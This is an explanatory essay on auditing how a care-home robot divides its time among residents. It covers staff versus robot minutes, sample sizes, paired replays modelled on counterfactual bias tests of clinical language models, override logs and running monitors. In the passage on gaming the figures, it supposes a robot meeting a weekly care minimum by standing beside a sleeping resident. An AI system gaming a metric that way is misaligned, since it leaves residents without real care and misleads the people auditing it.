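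Fewer staff visits are not always worse for residents. In *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes*, night staff used cameras to decide whom to help first and whom to leave undisturbed, and thought residents had calmer nights as a result. But *Can Technology Use Alleviate Workforce Needs in Finnish Assisted Living Services?* reports that there is little research on how night-time monitoring affects staffing.

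An audit should therefore record staff minutes and robot minutes separately for each resident, before and after the robot arrives. If Joan had 100 minutes of staff time a day and now has 85, plus 15 from the robot, her total is unchanged but she has lost 15 minutes with people. Auditors could also use these records to check whether carers are spending the time the robot saves with residents who cannot call. If they are, the robot's 30% coverage of that group in the coverage example might be part of a sensible plan.

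Recording staff time adds a lot of work. Staff in the Finnish trial needed about two minutes per visit to fill in the form. In a home with 40 residents and eight visits each a day, that would be more than ten hours of paperwork daily. It is more realistic to keep records for a week before the robot arrives and another week a few months later, or to record visits to a few randomly chosen residents each day.

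### What 40 residents can and cannot show

A home with 40 beds provides a small sample for statistical comparisons, though it is a normal size, at least in Norway, where Norman and Sjetne give an average of 42. If coverage typically varies by about 25 percentage points from resident to resident, a comparison of 10 residents with 30 would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of roughly 26 points. It would almost certainly detect the 45-point gap in the example, but it would miss a gap of 15 points more often than not.

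A reassuring audit result may mean very little. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that an audit can find nothing because there is no disparity, because it looked at the wrong features or because the group was too small. The result looks the same in all three cases. They tested an audit method on invented patients with built-in disparities. Whether the audit flagged a disparity depended less on its size than on how that size compared with the smallest disparity the audit could detect. A home should publish that minimum next to its result.

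The home can find out whether Vera herself is getting enough care without a statistical test, by measuring her care for longer. If her daily minutes typically vary by 10 around their average, 24 days of records are enough to estimate that average to within about 4 minutes, and 96 days to within about 2. An error of 4 minutes is too large for someone who gets 9 minutes a day, so an audit should run for about three months. It should run longer if her bad days come in clusters, as they might when a particular carer is on leave.

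Auditing responses to rare emergencies requires even more data. If the home has 26 falls in three months and staff reach every resident quickly, the true rate of slow responses could still be as high as 11%. Homes with the same software could combine their results, provided they define falls and waiting times the same way.

### Replaying an afternoon

An auditor can also test the software without waiting for more residents or more falls. In a paired replay, she takes a recorded moment, changes one detail that should make no difference, and runs the software again. For example, suppose a recording shows Ruth and five other residents waiting. The auditor adds a note that Ruth's son has complained to the manager. If Ruth moves up the queue, the software is giving priority to residents because of complaints.

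The basic measure is

order-change rate = moments when the order changes / moments replayed

The auditor should also record which way Ruth moves and how many minutes she gains or loses. If the changes help her as often as they hurt her, the software may be erratic, but it isn't consistently favouring complainers.

The best recent template for auditing a robot's division of attention is *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), by Aljohani, Ho and colleagues. They gave ten language models 352 real cases of children in an emergency department, then added one phrase to each case, such as a need for an interpreter, without changing the symptoms.

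In one study, researchers ran the original cases five times before looking for bias. They excluded one model because it gave the same answer all five times in under 4% of cases. Young and Matthews similarly checked one of their models by repeating 500 identical cases, and 0.4% of the answers changed. They ran this check through a different hosting service from their main test of that model, which makes the comparison less exact. A home should repeat its cases on the same system that runs the robot.

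The bias that Aljohani and colleagues found varied widely. A small model they had trained for triage changed 5% of its answers when they added a phrase, down from 16% before the training. A larger medical model changed 41%. They then added information that should matter. The trained model raised the urgency every time they added a seizure, and about 90% of the time when they added severe pain or new confusion. This last check is essential because software that ignored everything about a patient would never change its answers, and so would appear fair.

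Their results also show why the auditor should compare two versions of a detail. Before training, the small model changed 26% of its answers when told that the patient needed an interpreter, but it also changed 19% when told that the patient spoke English, so many of the changes probably came from adding any sentence at all. The direction of the changes was more informative, since the model rated 17% of cases as more urgent with the interpreter phrase and only 5% with the English phrase.

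The study used well-documented cases and standard phrases, but real notes are messier. A care robot may also respond to a resident's voice, so a written replay could miss some of the robot's bias. The auditor could play it recordings of the same request spoken in different accents or with slurred speech.

A paired replay will not find every unfair rule. If the robot serves only people who call, and Vera doesn't call, changing her name or age makes no difference. A useful extra test is to replay one of Peter's afternoons with his calls removed and his needs unchanged. If nobody comes, the home knows that its system depends on Peter being able to ask for help.

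Simulated shifts can test situations that the home has rarely seen. *Evaluating the Resilience of ICU Nurse Staffing Standard Operating Procedures* simulated a 20-bed intensive care unit under four patterns of demand and three staffing procedures, with 100 runs of each combination. A care home could test its robot's rule on a hundred simulated nights, each with two falls and only one carer. The simulation must include residents who need help but do not call, or it will overlook the same people the robot may be neglecting. It also can't show whether a real carer would ignore the third alert.

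### Overrides and queue jumps

The auditor next compares the order in which residents got help with the order that the written rule required. *Sociodemographic Disparities in Queue Jumping for Emergency Department Care* (Sangal, Su and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for 314,763 visits to two American emergency departments. Staff were normally supposed to take the most urgent patients first and, among equally urgent patients, whoever had arrived earliest. In 28.8% of visits, someone who was less urgent, or who was equally urgent but had arrived later, went ahead of the patient.

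After adjusting for urgency, crowding and other factors, the study found that this happened 11% more often to patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, than to privately insured patients, and 6% more often to Spanish speakers than to English speakers. It found no significant differences among the most urgent patients. Such small differences were detectable only because the study covered so many visits, and a 40-bed home would have too little data to detect them.

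Sangal and colleagues call these events "unexplained" queue jumps, but some may have had good reasons that the records did not contain. A care home can avoid this gap by logging the reason for each override. The auditor then adds up the minutes each resident gained and lost through overrides. Suppose carers moved Mrs Hill up 14 times in a month and never down, and nine of those changes delayed Joan. The auditor reads the logged reasons and asks a nurse, who is not told the residents' names, whether the changes were justified.

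If most of the overrides were justified, the rule is probably wrong. Perhaps Mrs Hill has started to need help that her care plan doesn't mention. If the usual reason for an override is "family asked", the manager should talk to the staff, and probably to the family. The manager should also ask why a month passed without any overrides, since carers may have stopped looking at the screen or may be afraid to leave a record.

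The auditor should also look for jumps that no staff member ordered. These suggest that the software is not following the home's rule, perhaps because the manufacturer has changed it.

### Who should see the records, and who should check them

These logs record intimate details, such as when Peter goes to the toilet and how often Joan says she is lonely. The draft standard by Winfield and colleagues has optional fields for sound clips and camera images, which an audit of waiting times doesn't need. Replacing names with codes does little to hide residents' identities in a small home, so strict limits on who may open the log will protect them better. Published reports should leave out results for very small groups, and the home should delete detailed entries once it no longer needs them for comparison with the next audit.

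The log also records carers' work, so managers should normally see overrides by shift and reason, without names.

People may also improve the figures without improving the care. The managers Ali and Li observed were considering a system that would record response times, partly to reassure families. If managers judge carers on these times, carers can most easily meet a five-minute standard by cancelling the call light and promising to come back. A robot could meet a weekly minimum by standing beside a sleeping resident for half an hour.

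Coverage is even easier to manipulate. If someone lowers the assessed need from 30 minutes to 12 for residents who cannot call, those residents' coverage rises from 30% to 75%, and the gap disappears even though they receive no more care. The person who assesses need should therefore not be responsible for the results. It also helps to keep some checks unannounced and to ask residents whether the help they got was useful.

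A reasonable arrangement is for an outside nurse to assess need and carry out the random visits, while a technician whom the manufacturer doesn't pay analyses the log and runs the replays. The manufacturer knows the software best and the manager knows the residents, but both have a stake in the result, because the manufacturer wants to sell robots and the manager's reputation depends on the outcome. The nurse and technician should report to the residents' council as well as the manager. The home must secure their access when it buys the robot, because a paired replay requires a working copy of the software. A small home that can't afford all this every quarter could share the nurse and technician with other homes.

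### Correct, then check again

When an audit finds a fault, the home needs a safe way to correct it. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes one for hospital software that reads medical images. The platform repeatedly measures each model's performance for patients of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. If a result breaches a set limit, the model returns to silent testing, where its output does not affect care. If the problem remains, the hospital returns to an earlier version. A care home could run a corrected rule silently for two weeks and compare the order in which it would have sent the robot to residents with the order the robot followed.

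Between full audits, the home can watch for small problems that persist. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a monitor that adds up small excesses over time, a method known as CUSUM. Suppose the home tolerates a coverage gap of 10 points between residents who can and cannot call. Each week it updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's gap − 10)

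If the gap is 14 points every week, an alarm set at 20 points for any single week won't go off. The running total grows by 4 points a week and reaches 20 after five weeks, at which point the home can investigate.

The home will have to set the alarm level from the first few months of use and adjust it if staff keep investigating false alarms. It should not copy the level from another home. When Roy and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind, its false alarms and missed changes depended far more on which simulated group of patients it was monitoring than on the disease. The home can't use the baseline from before the robot arrived either, because there was no robot coverage to measure.

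After any correction, the auditor should also check on the residents who lose time because of it. For example, a correction might raise robot time for residents who cannot call from 9 minutes a day to 18, but reduce it for the others from 15 to 12.
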